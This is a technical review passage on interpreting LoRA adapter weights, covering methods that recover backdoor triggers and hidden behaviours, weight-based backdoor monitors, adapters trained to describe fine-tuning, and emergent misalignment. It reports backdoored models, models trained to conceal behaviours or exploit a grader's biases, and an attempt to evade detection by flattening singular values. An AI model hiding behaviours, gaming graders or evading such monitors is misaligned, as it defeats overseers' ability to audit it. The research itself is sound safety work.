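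For each token in a candidate prompt, SCOPE computes the vector that reaches the adapted matrix, squares its projection onto each of the two read directions, and multiplies the two squares. A token therefore scores high only if its vector aligns with both directions. An evolutionary search then looks for prompts with high average scores, without generating any images. Finally, SCOPE generates images from a short list of prompts, with and without the adapter. It ranks prompts higher if their images are consistent, resemble those from the other listed prompts, and differ from the base model's.

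Qiu and colleagues measured the distance between the embeddings of these images and those of images made with the adapter's real trigger, where 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction. On adapters for real people, invented people and anime characters, SCOPE averaged 0.114, compared with 0.383 for the best other method that also had no information about the concept.

The most useful test for interpretation changed only which read directions SCOPE used. Replacing the leading directions with two random ones raised the distance from 0.114 to 0.334, and using the two with the smallest singular values raised it to 0.398. The leading directions therefore carry information about what the adapter was trained on. Most of SCOPE's performance also came from searching the weights, since leaving out the image-based selection raised the distance only to 0.130.

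Part of this success depends on readable triggers. In matched pairs of adapters for people, replacing a name with an opaque string in the training captions raised the average distance from 0.129 to 0.252, still below the 0.3 threshold that Qiu and colleagues use for a match. The prompts can also be hard to read. The prompt for a Brad Pitt adapter contained fragments such as "bradldpitt" among unrelated strings, and the images made the concept recognisable.

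Someone who knows about the method could try to defeat it by training an adapter with nearly equal singular values. Qiu and colleagues tried this and cut their measure of singular-value concentration by about 90%. The average distance rose from 0.112 to 0.162, but only 4% of the adapters that could still draw their subject escaped detection. They tested only one version of this attack and warn that failing to find a revealing prompt doesn't show that an adapter is harmless.

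SCOPE finds a prompt for the adapter as a whole but doesn't label either read direction. If the adapter learned a face and a background together, the leading directions could mix the two and still lead to the right images.

### Monitoring the write directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the left singular vectors instead. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's in the attention output and last MLP matrices, the two kinds that write into the residual stream, and keep the top 20 left singular vectors of each difference. When a fine-tuned behaviour is active, it should push the residual stream along some of these directions. Their monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with each direction during normal use, and flags any input whose similarity falls outside that range.

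The weights determine which directions the monitor measures, but setting the normal range along each one still takes ordinary data. If inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the nth one sets a new high or low along a given direction, and so gets flagged, is about 2/n. With 40 directions per layer in a 32-layer model, the monitor could wrongly flag about a quarter of normal inputs after 10,000 examples and about 0.3% after a million. These are upper bounds because one unusual input often sets records along several directions at once.

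Zhong and Raghunathan tested five LoRA models, each with a different type of backdoor. For four of them, the monitor flagged at least 97% of prompts containing the trigger and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of normal inputs. For the fifth, it flagged 27% of prompts containing the trigger before the model answered and 67% afterward. They attribute the lower rate to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the normal data and had already widened the recorded range. They got a much better result after changing the trigger words.

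The largest singular values don't always belong to the most informative directions. In a fully fine-tuned model with a backdoor, Zhong and Raghunathan found one direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. It ranked twelfth in its matrix, so someone who inspected only the top few would have missed it.

A flag shows that an input is unusual along some direction, but not what the direction means. Zhong and Raghunathan ran three popular instruction-tuned models on a million transcripts and had a language model label each direction by summarising its ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring transcripts. Some labels were informative. For example, far more of Qwen's directions than the other models' involved emoji, and Qwen did use more emoji when tested. But between 47% and 67% of each model's labels contained "multilingual", a word too common to tell many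 directions apart. A behaviour that never occurs in the transcripts can't appear in the labels, so the method won't describe a backdoor unless the trigger is in the data.

### Training a model to describe the change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a second adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They made 4,760 rank-one adapters, each of which caused a model to bring up a specific topic when the prompt contained a secret three-digit code. They trained the describing adapter on all but 100 of these, then applied it to models with the remaining adapters and asked each what topic it had been trained on. For Qwen3-4B, one of the models they tested, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 without the describing adapter.

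When Goel and colleagues trained a describing adapter to report the code instead of the topic, it failed on all 100 test adapters for each of the five base models they tried. They speculate that a model can find out what it would say by partly setting off the behaviour, but can't easily work backwards from a trigger detector to the input that satisfies it. This explanation fits the results of De Schamphelaere and colleagues, who also failed to recover three-digit codes from read directions but often recovered the payload from write directions.

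The describing adapter also didn't transfer between tasks. One trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 when asked about models trained on news stories. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) got much further with a larger model and more varied training examples. It used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were additionally trained not to admit to them. An automated investigator with access to the paper's adapter included the right behaviour among its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

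These adapters' reports still describe what a model does more often than when or why it does it. Shenoy and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. Their adapter's reports often revealed the willingness to comply but never mentioned the cipher. Another model had learned to exploit 52 biases in the system that graded its answers. The adapter revealed 16 of the resulting habits, but not the goal of scoring well with the grader.

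Both methods run the fine-tuned model, so neither reads the weights alone. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter works from the weights or from the activations those weights produce. *LoRAcles* describes a stricter approach, in which a language model takes adapter weights as input and answers questions about them. The adapters used to train this model are themselves trained on small sets of ordinary documents, so nobody has to label behaviours by hand. *LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench. According to the model card for one version, *LoRAcle*, the system compresses the weight changes into a series of vectors, inserts them into the residual stream of the base model, and never runs the fine-tuned model.

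These results suggest that the one-bit limit in *From LoRA to Language* came from the networks used there rather than from the weights, though answering a question is easier than reconstructing a document. An answer about the whole adapter still doesn't show what any individual component does.

### What spectral summaries measure

Some statistics use only the singular values. The stable rank of an update is

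(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²) / σ₁²

An update with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 12/9, or about 1.3, because one direction dominates. If all four were equal, the stable rank would be 4. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained adapters of many ranks on three language tasks and found that the stable rank grew much more slowly than the rank they set. A rank-64 adapter may therefore have only a few directions with large singular values.

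We can't tell from the stable rank what those directions are for. Replacing the singular vectors with random perpendicular ones would destroy whatever the adapter had learned but leave the stable rank unchanged.

Singular values aren't a reliable guide to importance either. *LoRA-Lens* tracks capacity utilisation, the share of an adapter's rank that carries a meaningful part of its size. In five models, this fell from 1.0 to between 0.43 and 0.83 during training, and it fell two to three times as much in value matrices as in query matrices. But in the three models checked, predictions were roughly 30 to 350 times more sensitive to changes in the value adapters' B matrices than in the query adapters' B matrices. Cutting the query adapters' rank was safe in the models tested, but cutting the value adapters' rank could do harm, even though they used less of it.

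If the stable rank is low, one could also keep only the largest singular component in each matrix, run the model, and see whether it now reveals a hidden behaviour. This could work if training had put the behaviour in the largest component and its concealment in smaller ones. But nothing about gradient descent particularly favours that separation, and each singular component could just as easily mix the two.

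### What could activate a component and what does

A read direction shows which inputs would activate a component, but whether those inputs occur depends on the frozen model and the prompts people send. The formula at the start of this section multiplies each singular value by v·x, and the update's weights contain no information about x.

Suppose that an update has two components, and we know how large their activations typically are.

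| | Singular value | Typical size of v·x | Typical size of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Component 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Component 1 looks five times as important as component 2 by singular value, but component 2 adds eight times as much to the output in use. Such a reversal is plausible in real models because activation vectors are much larger along some directions than others. Multiplying each σ² by the average of (v·x)² over realistic inputs gives a better ranking, but it requires running the model.

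The inputs should come from the adapted model rather than the base model, since components in early layers change what later ones receive. SCOPE partly addresses this problem by computing the vectors that its candidate prompts produce. It leaves out the query matrices in the image generator, whose inputs depend on the partly finished image and can't be known without generating one. Recording activations over many inputs is a separate method that gives much better evidence about what activates a component.

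### Structure spread over several matrices

An SVD of one matrix can't show how that matrix works with others. In attention, the score that determines how much a token with vector x attends to one with vector y is, leaving aside scaling and position, the dot product of a query and a key. If an adapter changes both matrices, the score includes the term

(ΔW_Q x)·(ΔW_K y)

For rank-one updates, this term equals σ_Q σ_K (u_Q·u_K)(v_Q·x)(v_K·y). It makes tokens that match v_Q attend more to tokens that match v_K if the write directions u_Q and u_K point the same way, and less if they point in opposite directions. If they are perpendicular, the term is zero. Each SVD gives only one write direction, so determining the effect requires both.

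Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, argues that analyzing weight matrices one at a time can miss a learned algorithm, because components that look negligible in each matrix can be essential in combination. Xu trained small transformers from scratch on three kinds of modular arithmetic, then simplified the total change in their weights. In the two smaller model sizes, the full models scored 98–99%. Keeping only the 64 largest singular components of each matrix, about half of them, reduced accuracy to between 3% and 87%, depending on the training settings. Keeping only five directions of the training path, each of which changes all the matrices together, recovered at least 93%.

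This result only partly carries over to adapters. Xu's weight changes used nearly the full rank of each matrix, while a rank-8 update has at most eight nonzero singular values, so an analyst can keep them all and lose nothing to truncation. The result is a bigger concern for methods that keep only the top one or two components, and for any attempt to explain one component without the others it works with.

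The evidence from adapters is more encouraging. Qiu and colleagues divided the places that SCOPE inspects into three groups and left out each group in turn. The average distance rose from 0.114 to between 0.131 and 0.183, depending on the group, which is still far better than the 0.334 from random directions. No single group was essential, which suggests that several parts of the adapter held usable traces of the concept. But these adapters mostly had one dominant subject to learn. An adapter that learned a procedure with several steps, or a behaviour with a complicated condition, would be a harder test.

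Researchers can look for interactions by comparing write directions in query and key updates, or by tracing an early component's output to the read directions of later ones. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of components. The rank-8 adapters in *From LoRA to Language* change 252 matrices, which gives 2,016 components and about two million pairs. In many of those pairs, the components can affect each other only through the frozen model's nonlinear layers.

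## Finding which inputs activate a component

To find which inputs activate a component, researchers run text through the adapted model, record the component's activation at every token, and look for what the inputs with the strongest activations have in common. Much of this method comes from work on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, whose activations are exactly zero on most tokens. The activation of a component in a plain LoRA adapter is almost never zero, so its strongest activations can reveal much less about what the component responds to.

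### From activations to a description

The adapted layer already computes the component activation a·x before applying B, so recording it takes only a few lines of code. For each component, the researcher keeps the few dozen passages with the highest activations. A person or a language model reads them and proposes a description, such as "chemical formulas". Finally, the researcher tests whether the description predicts the component's activation on other text.

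*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) identifies two main systems for automating these steps. In OpenAI's 2023 system, a language model reads only the description and predicts the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. EleutherAI's Delphi costs about 150 times less, partly because the model has the simpler task of judging whether a passage activates the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description.

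When an adapter's rank is above one, the researcher must choose which set of components to record, and many of the activations may be redundant. In *Behind the Scenes*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained rank-32 adapters that let Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, recognise emotions. On 100 recordings, about three directions on average accounted for 90% of the total squared size of the 32 activations. A randomly initialised adapter needed 5.5 times as many directions to reach 90%. The trained components mostly varied together in a few patterns, so 32 separate descriptions would largely repeat each other.

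The choice of tokens to examine also matters. In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling (2026) found that adapters trained to tell apart the senses of a word learned new directions mainly at the tokens critical to the task. Averaging activations over a whole passage could hide a response concentrated at those tokens.

The backdoor adapters of De Schamphelaere and colleagues offer a rare test of the method because their triggers are known. For each read direction, the researchers searched up to 10 million short spans of web text for the 16 that matched it best. When the trigger was a topic word, 49% of these spans mentioned it, compared with 69% of the texts generated by their trained model. When the trigger was a three-digit code, only 5% of the spans mentioned it, probably because requests to authenticate with a particular code are rare on ordinary web pages.

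### A rank-one adapter trained on reasoning traces

Ward and colleagues applied the procedure to every component of an adapter. They trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which doesn't normally reason at length before answering, on 1,000 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Their rank-one adapter changes seven matrices in each of the model's 64 layers, four in the attention block and three in the MLP block. It therefore has 448 components, each with one activation at every token.

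The researchers ran the training traces through the adapted model and kept the 64 passages that most strongly activated each component. For each component, GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, read these passages and wrote a description of at most ten words. In the same reply, it graded the component as clear and specific, as broad but consistent, or as a mixture of several things. For comparison, the researchers applied the same steps to the first 60 neurons of each MLP block in the original model. GPT-5 mini graded 22% of the components as clear and specific, about the same share as for the neurons.

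The components and neurons differed more in what they responded to. Descriptions of components more often involved answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols or phrases that steer the reasoning. One component responded to "Wait" and the punctuation around it, another to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the position numbers in chemical names. Ward and colleagues hand-picked these examples, so they don't show how clear a typical component is.

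The grades are also weak evidence. GPT-5 mini wrote and graded each description using the same 64 passages, and the descriptions were never tested on new text. Its prompt also specified that features should be monosemantic, which may have raised the grades of both components and neurons. All the passages came from the training traces, so a component labelled "single-letter variables" might respond just as strongly to something that never appears in those traces. Ward and colleagues suspect that such descriptions often miss a component's true role.

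They then used ablation to find out which components affect the output. They removed components singly and by layer, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects. MLP components mattered more than attention components, and those on the gate projection, one of the three MLP matrices, had the largest average effect. (Despite its name, this matrix has nothing to do with gates on components.) Removing whole groups of components gave these benchmark scores, in percent:

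| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.3 | 83.4 | 49.0 |
| With the adapter | 50.0 | 91.0 | 58.1 |
| Adapter without its attention components | 36.7 | 90.0 | 51.5 |
| Adapter without its MLP components | 13.3 | 84.4 | 50.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.0 | 92.2 | 59.1 |

Without its MLP components, the adapter lost most of its gain on all three tests. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model did worse than the original, though by only three answers out of 30. Removing the attention components also reduced the gain, by 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 83% for the MLP components. These losses add up to more than the whole gain, so the two groups must depend on each other, and the gain can't be divided into a fixed share for each.

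These ablations show which parts of the adapter matter, but they don't test any of the descriptions. A direct test would be to ablate the "Wait" component and see whether the model writes "Wait" less often. The study comes closest with an inconclusive steering experiment, in which the model tended to backtrack and write "Wait" when steered at more than 50 times the normal activation. Steering that strong takes the model far outside its usual range, so the result doesn't show what the components do at normal strength.

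### What the strongest examples leave out

Suppose that a component has an activation of 10 on "Wait", which makes up one token in a thousand, and an activation of 1 or −1 on every other token. In a million tokens, its contributions would be as follows, if the write direction has length one:

| Token | Number of tokens | Size of activation | Sum of squared contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 1,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
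| Anything else | 999,000 | 1 | 999,000 |

The 64 strongest examples would all be "Wait", so the component would get the top grade, even though 91% of what it adds, measured by squared size, would go to other tokens. For an SAE feature that responded only to "Wait", the second row would be zero and the description would be complete.

One of Ward and colleagues' examples shows signs of this problem. They had to apply a threshold to make the chemical-name component's strongest activations visible in a full passage.

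A component's activation can also have a large constant part, and ranking tokens by activation reveals only the variation around it. The adapters in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* added vectors along nearly the same line on related and unrelated text. The researchers averaged these vectors and added the average to the original model on every input. This reproduced part of the adapter's effect, so the constant part mattered. The adapter's vectors also sometimes became much larger on the first few tokens of a text, so a list of the strongest examples could fill up with document openings.

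In an experiment from the same paper, researchers trained a single vector to make a model choose risky options only when a trigger was present. They added this vector at the last token of every prompt, and the model behaved as intended almost perfectly on new prompts of the kind used in training. Since the vector was always the same, the frozen model must have made the behaviour depend on the trigger, probably through its attention layers. A LoRA component with a constant activation could work in the same way, and its activating inputs would then reveal nothing about the trigger.

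A LoRA component's strong negative activations need a description too, because the inputs that cause them may be quite different from those that cause strong positive ones. One component covers both ends of a line, whereas an SAE needs two features to do so because an SAE feature's activation can't be negative. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied the unusual SAE features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Most of the very frequent ones came in pairs with nearly opposite read directions and nearly opposite write directions.

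Sun and colleagues also found that some frequently active features followed a token's distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, while others followed its part of speech or how uncertain the model was about the next token. Such patterns are hard to spot by reading a list of passages. The researchers found the position features by correlating activations with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Anyone describing a LoRA component can easily run the same check first.

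Other features seemed to depend on what the current passage was about. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and used a language model to judge which of the two features each continuation resembled. Its judgments were uncertain in 2–5% of cases when its examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The strongest examples of such a direction, gathered from many documents, would look unrelated even if its role within each document was clear.

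The examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead, even when features are sparse. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained sparse features to reproduce the changes that fine-tuning had made to a model's MLP blocks. Descriptions of these features scored 0.82–0.84 at picking out the strongest activating examples, but only 0.69–0.73 on examples drawn evenly from all activating text, where 0.5 is chance. The gap is likely to be larger for a plain LoRA component, which has many more weak activations.

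Reading examples from the whole range is better: the strongest positive and negative activations, moderate ones, and a random sample. Varied examples also help. De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared descriptions of SAE features based on texts their model generated, which tend to be alike, with descriptions based on passages from a corpus. The descriptions based on generated texts covered 38% of the new passages that activated the feature, and those based on the corpus covered 71%.

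### Testing a description

A test that uses only the strongest examples also favours descriptions that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pictures of dogs and cats but not on bears, monkeys or flamingos. "Animal" describes the pictures that activate the neuron as well as "pet" does. To rule out "animal", the test has to include animals that don't activate the neuron.

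Researchers examined 18 ways of scoring descriptions and checked whether each score fell when they made the correct labels too narrow or too broad. Only five methods passed this check. One was correlation, which suits LoRA components because it needs no cut-off between active and inactive. But correlation requires representative inputs. It failed when the researchers calculated it on a mixture of the most strongly activating inputs and random ones, which is how OpenAI's system chooses its test passages.

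Representative tests cost more because most concepts are rare, so most random inputs don't contain them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that having people check one description against a full set of images would cost about $600. They cut the number of images needed about 30-fold by choosing more images that strongly activated the neuron and seemed to fit the description, then correcting for the uneven sampling.

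The way test passages are prepared can also give away the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing tests of 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. The software had cropped most of the activating passages so that the strongest activation was on the middle token. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description, scored 0.979, where 0.5 is chance. The language models given the descriptions scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, but a rule based only on the number of marks, which depended less on the reconstruction, still scored 0.969.

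A simple way to detect this problem is to shuffle the descriptions, so that the scorer gets descriptions of other features. When Chen cut passages from ordinary text at random points, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations. With shuffled descriptions, the correlation fell to 0.013, so the original score depended on the descriptions. But shuffling can't show that the direction itself is meaningful. In one experiment that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews, people found patterns in the strongest examples about as often for random directions as for real ones.

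Even a sound test can give unstable results for a single feature. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same SAE features several times with different random sets of example passages. Average scores stayed fairly steady, but a feature's score from OpenAI's method on one set did not predict its score on another. The ten highest-scoring features on one set overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance. A researcher who plans to report an adapter's few clearest components should therefore check that they still score near the top on new passages.

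### Training a sparse autoencoder on the adapter

Another approach is to find sparse features in the adapter's activations and describe those instead of the components. Ward and colleagues trained an SAE on their adapter's activations. About 2,000 of its features were in use after training, with an average of 16 active at each token. GPT-5 mini gave 62% of them the top grade and called another 22% broad but consistent. The examples the researchers chose to show include a feature for "is" meaning "equals" and one for the formula for the volume of a sphere.

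Some of the rise from 22% to 62% may reflect the sparsity of SAE features rather than clear features that were spread over several components. The SAE features went through the same grading, with no test on new text, and 64 examples can cover much of what a feature does if it is active on only a few tokens. Training an SAE on the activations of an untrained adapter would help separate the two explanations.

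The result also depends on the arbitrary lengths of the read directions. Doubling the length of a read direction doubles that component's activations, so errors in reproducing them count four times as much when the SAE is trained. Multiplying each activation by the length of the component's write direction before training would remove this dependence.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) trained SAEs on what an adapter changes in the residual stream. The study used four adapters for Google's Gemma-2-9B, with ranks from 4 to 32, trained on 10,000 instruction-following examples. At six layers, it subtracted the original model's activations from the adapted model's and trained an SAE on the differences. It compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs trained on the original model.

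Gemma Scope reproduced the differences less accurately than guessing zero would. Its error was 1.13 to 2.46 times the size of the difference vectors, compared with 1 for guessing zero. The new SAEs had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on text not used to train them. Prasanth K concludes that tools made for the original model may miss what an adapter adds, and proposes training an SAE for each adapter.

The errors don't establish that conclusion, because Gemma Scope was trained to reproduce whole activation vectors and the test gives it activation differences instead. Its SAEs also add a constant vector to every output, which alone can produce an error above 1 when the difference is small. A fairer test would run Gemma Scope on the adapted model's full activations and check whether the error is larger than on the original model's.

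The study's other main evidence is that the directions in the two sets of SAEs hardly match. Features in the new SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.071 with their closest matches in Gemma Scope. Prasanth K compares this with the value of about zero expected for a single random pair, but the best match among 16,384 random directions in this space would be about 0.067. The study also reports an average angle of about 74 degrees between the main subspaces of the two sets, where random subspaces of the same size would give about 77. The new directions are therefore nearly unrelated to the old ones, but SAEs that had learned almost nothing would give similar results.

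Prasanth K equates the differences with BAx, the adapter's direct contribution, but after the first adapted layer they also include the frozen layers' responses to earlier changes. Their average size grows from about 20 at layer 5 to about 330 at layer 38. A feature found at layer 38 describes the accumulated effect of many components. The study's main limitation, according to Prasanth K, is that the adapted models gave the same outputs as the original on test prompts. Nobody could therefore check whether the features were related to a change in behaviour.

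Hu, Ward and colleagues took their sparse features from a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to reason like DeepSeek R1, which clearly changed its behaviour. They used a language model to sort 7,000 of the features by the text that activated them. About 48% responded to things that any language model tracks, such as punctuation and common words, and 37% to technical content in mathematics, science and code. Only 8.6% were clearly connected to the habits of reasoning models, such as going back over an assumption. The activating text shows where fine-tuning changed the computation, but the original model may already have represented the same things.

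## Assigning roles to rank-one adapters that cause broad misalignment

Testing what each part of an adapter does is easier when the adapter has few parts and causes a large change in behaviour. Emergent misalignment offers such a case. A model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice or code with hidden security flaws, also starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. It may argue, for example, that women are inferior to men or that AI should take over. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, conclude that much about the mechanism remains unresolved. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it far from universal among 12 open-source models.

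Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking the model eight open-ended questions and sampling many answers to each. A language model then scores every answer out of 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

### Nine adapters and their assigned roles

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, tried to cause broad misalignment with as few trained parameters as possible. They added a rank-one adapter to the last MLP matrix in each of nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 48-layer chat model. After training on bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. A set of 336 rank-32 adapters covering every layer reached 18.8%.

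Each of the nine adapters has only one component, so it has no others to mix with, and it writes directly into the residual stream. The researchers think of the read vectors as "if" filters and the write vectors as "then" behaviours.

To find out what the filters respond to, they collected four groups of answers, aligned and misaligned on both medical and non-medical subjects. They got the medical answers by adding context such as "I am a doctor" to the questions. They then trained logistic regressions (simple linear classifiers) to tell pairs of groups apart using only the nine activations. Every classifier was right more than 60% of the time on average. The best, which separated aligned from misaligned medical answers, was right 69% of the time.

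Guessing would score 50% if the groups were equal in size. Two bell-shaped distributions about one standard deviation apart would give an accuracy of 69%, so the activations for the two groups probably overlap heavily. The adapters carry some information about subject and alignment, but not enough to separate the groups reliably.

The researchers assigned roles from the classifiers' coefficients, the weights on each adapter's activation. To reduce noise, they first retrained the classifiers on the tokens most responsible for the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' predictions.

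| Groups compared | Adapters with sizeable coefficients | Role inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and non-medical answers, all misaligned | 2 | Misalignment in medical contexts |
| Misaligned and aligned answers, all non-medical | 6 | General misalignment |

Soligo and colleagues conclude that six of the nine adapters contribute to general misalignment and two specialise in the fine-tuning domain, which leaves one without an assigned role.

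The coefficients are weaker evidence than they appear in the table, because an adapter with a small coefficient may still carry the relevant information. If two adapters carried the same information, a classifier could give nearly all the weight to one of them, especially if its training penalises large coefficients. Fitting a separate classifier to each adapter's activation would reveal such duplicates.

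The comparison behind the medical role also can't distinguish an adapter that detects bad medical advice from one that detects medical text of any quality, or the phrase "I am a doctor". The general role is uncertain because, once a model has started a misaligned answer, an adapter may activate in response to that text whether or not it helped produce it.

These objections concern what activates the adapters, but the effects of the adapters are more important evidence. The researchers steered the model with the two subsets separately and report that the effects matched the assigned roles, with some adapters specialising in the medical context and others producing general misalignment. This result makes the division into two groups much more credible. But the test used subsets, so it supports a role for each group more than a label for each adapter. The roles may also differ in another training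 run, since the same team found that a single rank-one adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment.

In a model with adapters at every layer, the team removed those from the first 12 and last 12 layers, half of the total, and misalignment fell by only about 25%. Most of the misalignment therefore depends on the middle layers.

### A write vector that doesn't match the misalignment direction

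Soligo and colleagues also looked for misalignment in the model's activations. At each layer, they subtracted the average residual stream over aligned answers from the average over misaligned answers. When they added the resulting direction to the original chat model's residual stream at a single middle layer, up to 50% of its answers were misaligned. They then ablated the direction from fine-tuned models by removing the part of each residual-stream vector that lies along it.

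| Fine-tuned model | Direction removed | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine rank-one adapters, medical advice | Each layer's own direction | 11.25% | 0% |
| Nine rank-one adapters, medical advice | One direction, from layer 24 | 11.25% | 1% |
| 336 rank-32 adapters, extreme sports advice | One direction, from the nine-adapter medical model | 20.2% | 4.5% |

The last row shows that a direction found in one model also matters in another model trained on a different dataset with far larger adapters. In a 2025 talk, Soligo and colleagues reported that directions extracted from different misaligned models had cosine similarities above 0.8.

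The adapters barely write along this direction. When the researchers trained a single rank-one adapter, its write vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer. This is higher than the value of about 0.014 typical for two random directions in the 5,120-dimensional residual stream, but it means that only 0.16% of the write vector's squared length lies along the misalignment direction.

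The two vectors nevertheless have related effects. When the researchers steered the model with each one separately, the similarity between the resulting changes in later layers reached 0.42, well above what random vectors gave.

A simple example shows how both results can hold. Let s, p and q be perpendicular directions of length one, and suppose that

write vector = 0.2s + 0.98p

misalignment direction = 0.2s + 0.98q

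The cosine similarity is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If later layers amplify s about 4.2 times as strongly as p and q, the similarity of the results is about 0.42. If only s affects whether an answer is misaligned, the two vectors cause the same behaviour even though they are almost perpendicular. Later layers could also turn p and q into similar changes, so the vectors could have the same effect without sharing a component at the layer where they enter. Soligo and colleagues found some evidence for both explanations.

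Part of that evidence is that removing the misalignment direction from the write vector lowered misalignment by 30%. In the example above, this would remove only 4% of the write vector's s. A larger loss would make sense if the misalignment direction contained much more of s than the write vector did. For instance, if the misalignment direction's share were 0.55 and the write vector's were 0.07, their similarity would still be about 0.04, but the removal would take away 30% of the write vector's s. In that case, if misalignment rose in proportion to s, which is surely too simple, more than 99% of the write vector's squared length would have nothing to do with misalignment.

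Removing the same direction from the whole residual stream at layer 24 lowered misalignment by 76%. This drop may not be due entirely to removing the adapter's output, because the ablation also removed whatever the original model had put along that direction. The model's only adapter was at layer 24, so all the computation before it was the original model's.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give a more general argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small changes, adding a vector v to a layer changes the model's output by approximately Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to that layer. If J sends some vector v₀ to zero, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which of them the model "really" uses. However, J changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt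 may matter on another.

Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. They compared steering vectors found by two methods for five traits, such as politeness, in two models. The pairs had cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Two vectors that barely changed the trait would also differ this little in effect, so the comparison is informative only where each vector clearly changed the trait relative to no steering.

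Learned vectors also vary from run to run. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* describes models that learned which numerical function a meaningless codename stood for. Vectors trained from different random seeds had little similarity to each other. They also had little similarity to an obvious candidate, the activation on the function's real name minus the activation on the codename.

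*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* seems to provide evidence against this, since it reports high cosine similarities between the weight updates from different harmful tasks. But the similarity could partly come from shared random starting values, which made A matrices similar across tasks in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*.

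Comparing this adapter's write vector with known directions would have given a similarity of 0.04 and wrongly suggested that the adapter had nothing to do with misalignment. High similarity can also mislead. Soligo and colleagues extracted directions for narrower kinds of misalignment that had similarities of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general direction, yet steering with the gender direction could make every misaligned answer sexist. Researchers should therefore name a component by what happens when they amplify or remove it, and treat its similarity to a known direction as at most a reason to run that test.

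### Does the write vector turn when misalignment begins?

If the final write vector is hard to interpret, how it develops during training might be more informative. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues tied the onset of misalignment to a sudden rotation of the vector. According to the summary in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the adapter learns the directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The change is visible in the adapter's parameters and in how misalignment responds to scaling.

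The measure of rotation compares the vector v at step t with its values five steps earlier and later:

c(t) = cosine similarity of (v₍ₜ₋₅₎ − vₜ) and (v₍ₜ₊₅₎ − vₜ)

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and c is −1. A right-angle turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives 1.

A peak in c can look like a turn when steady progress has only dropped relative to random movement and the vector is still heading for the same place. Suppose that each five-step movement consists of steady progress of length 1 plus unrelated random movement of length n. Then c is about −1/(1 + n²), which is −0.8 when n is 0.5 and −0.1 when n is 3. Some turning is also likely in any training run, harmful or not, because B starts at zero and has to acquire a direction.

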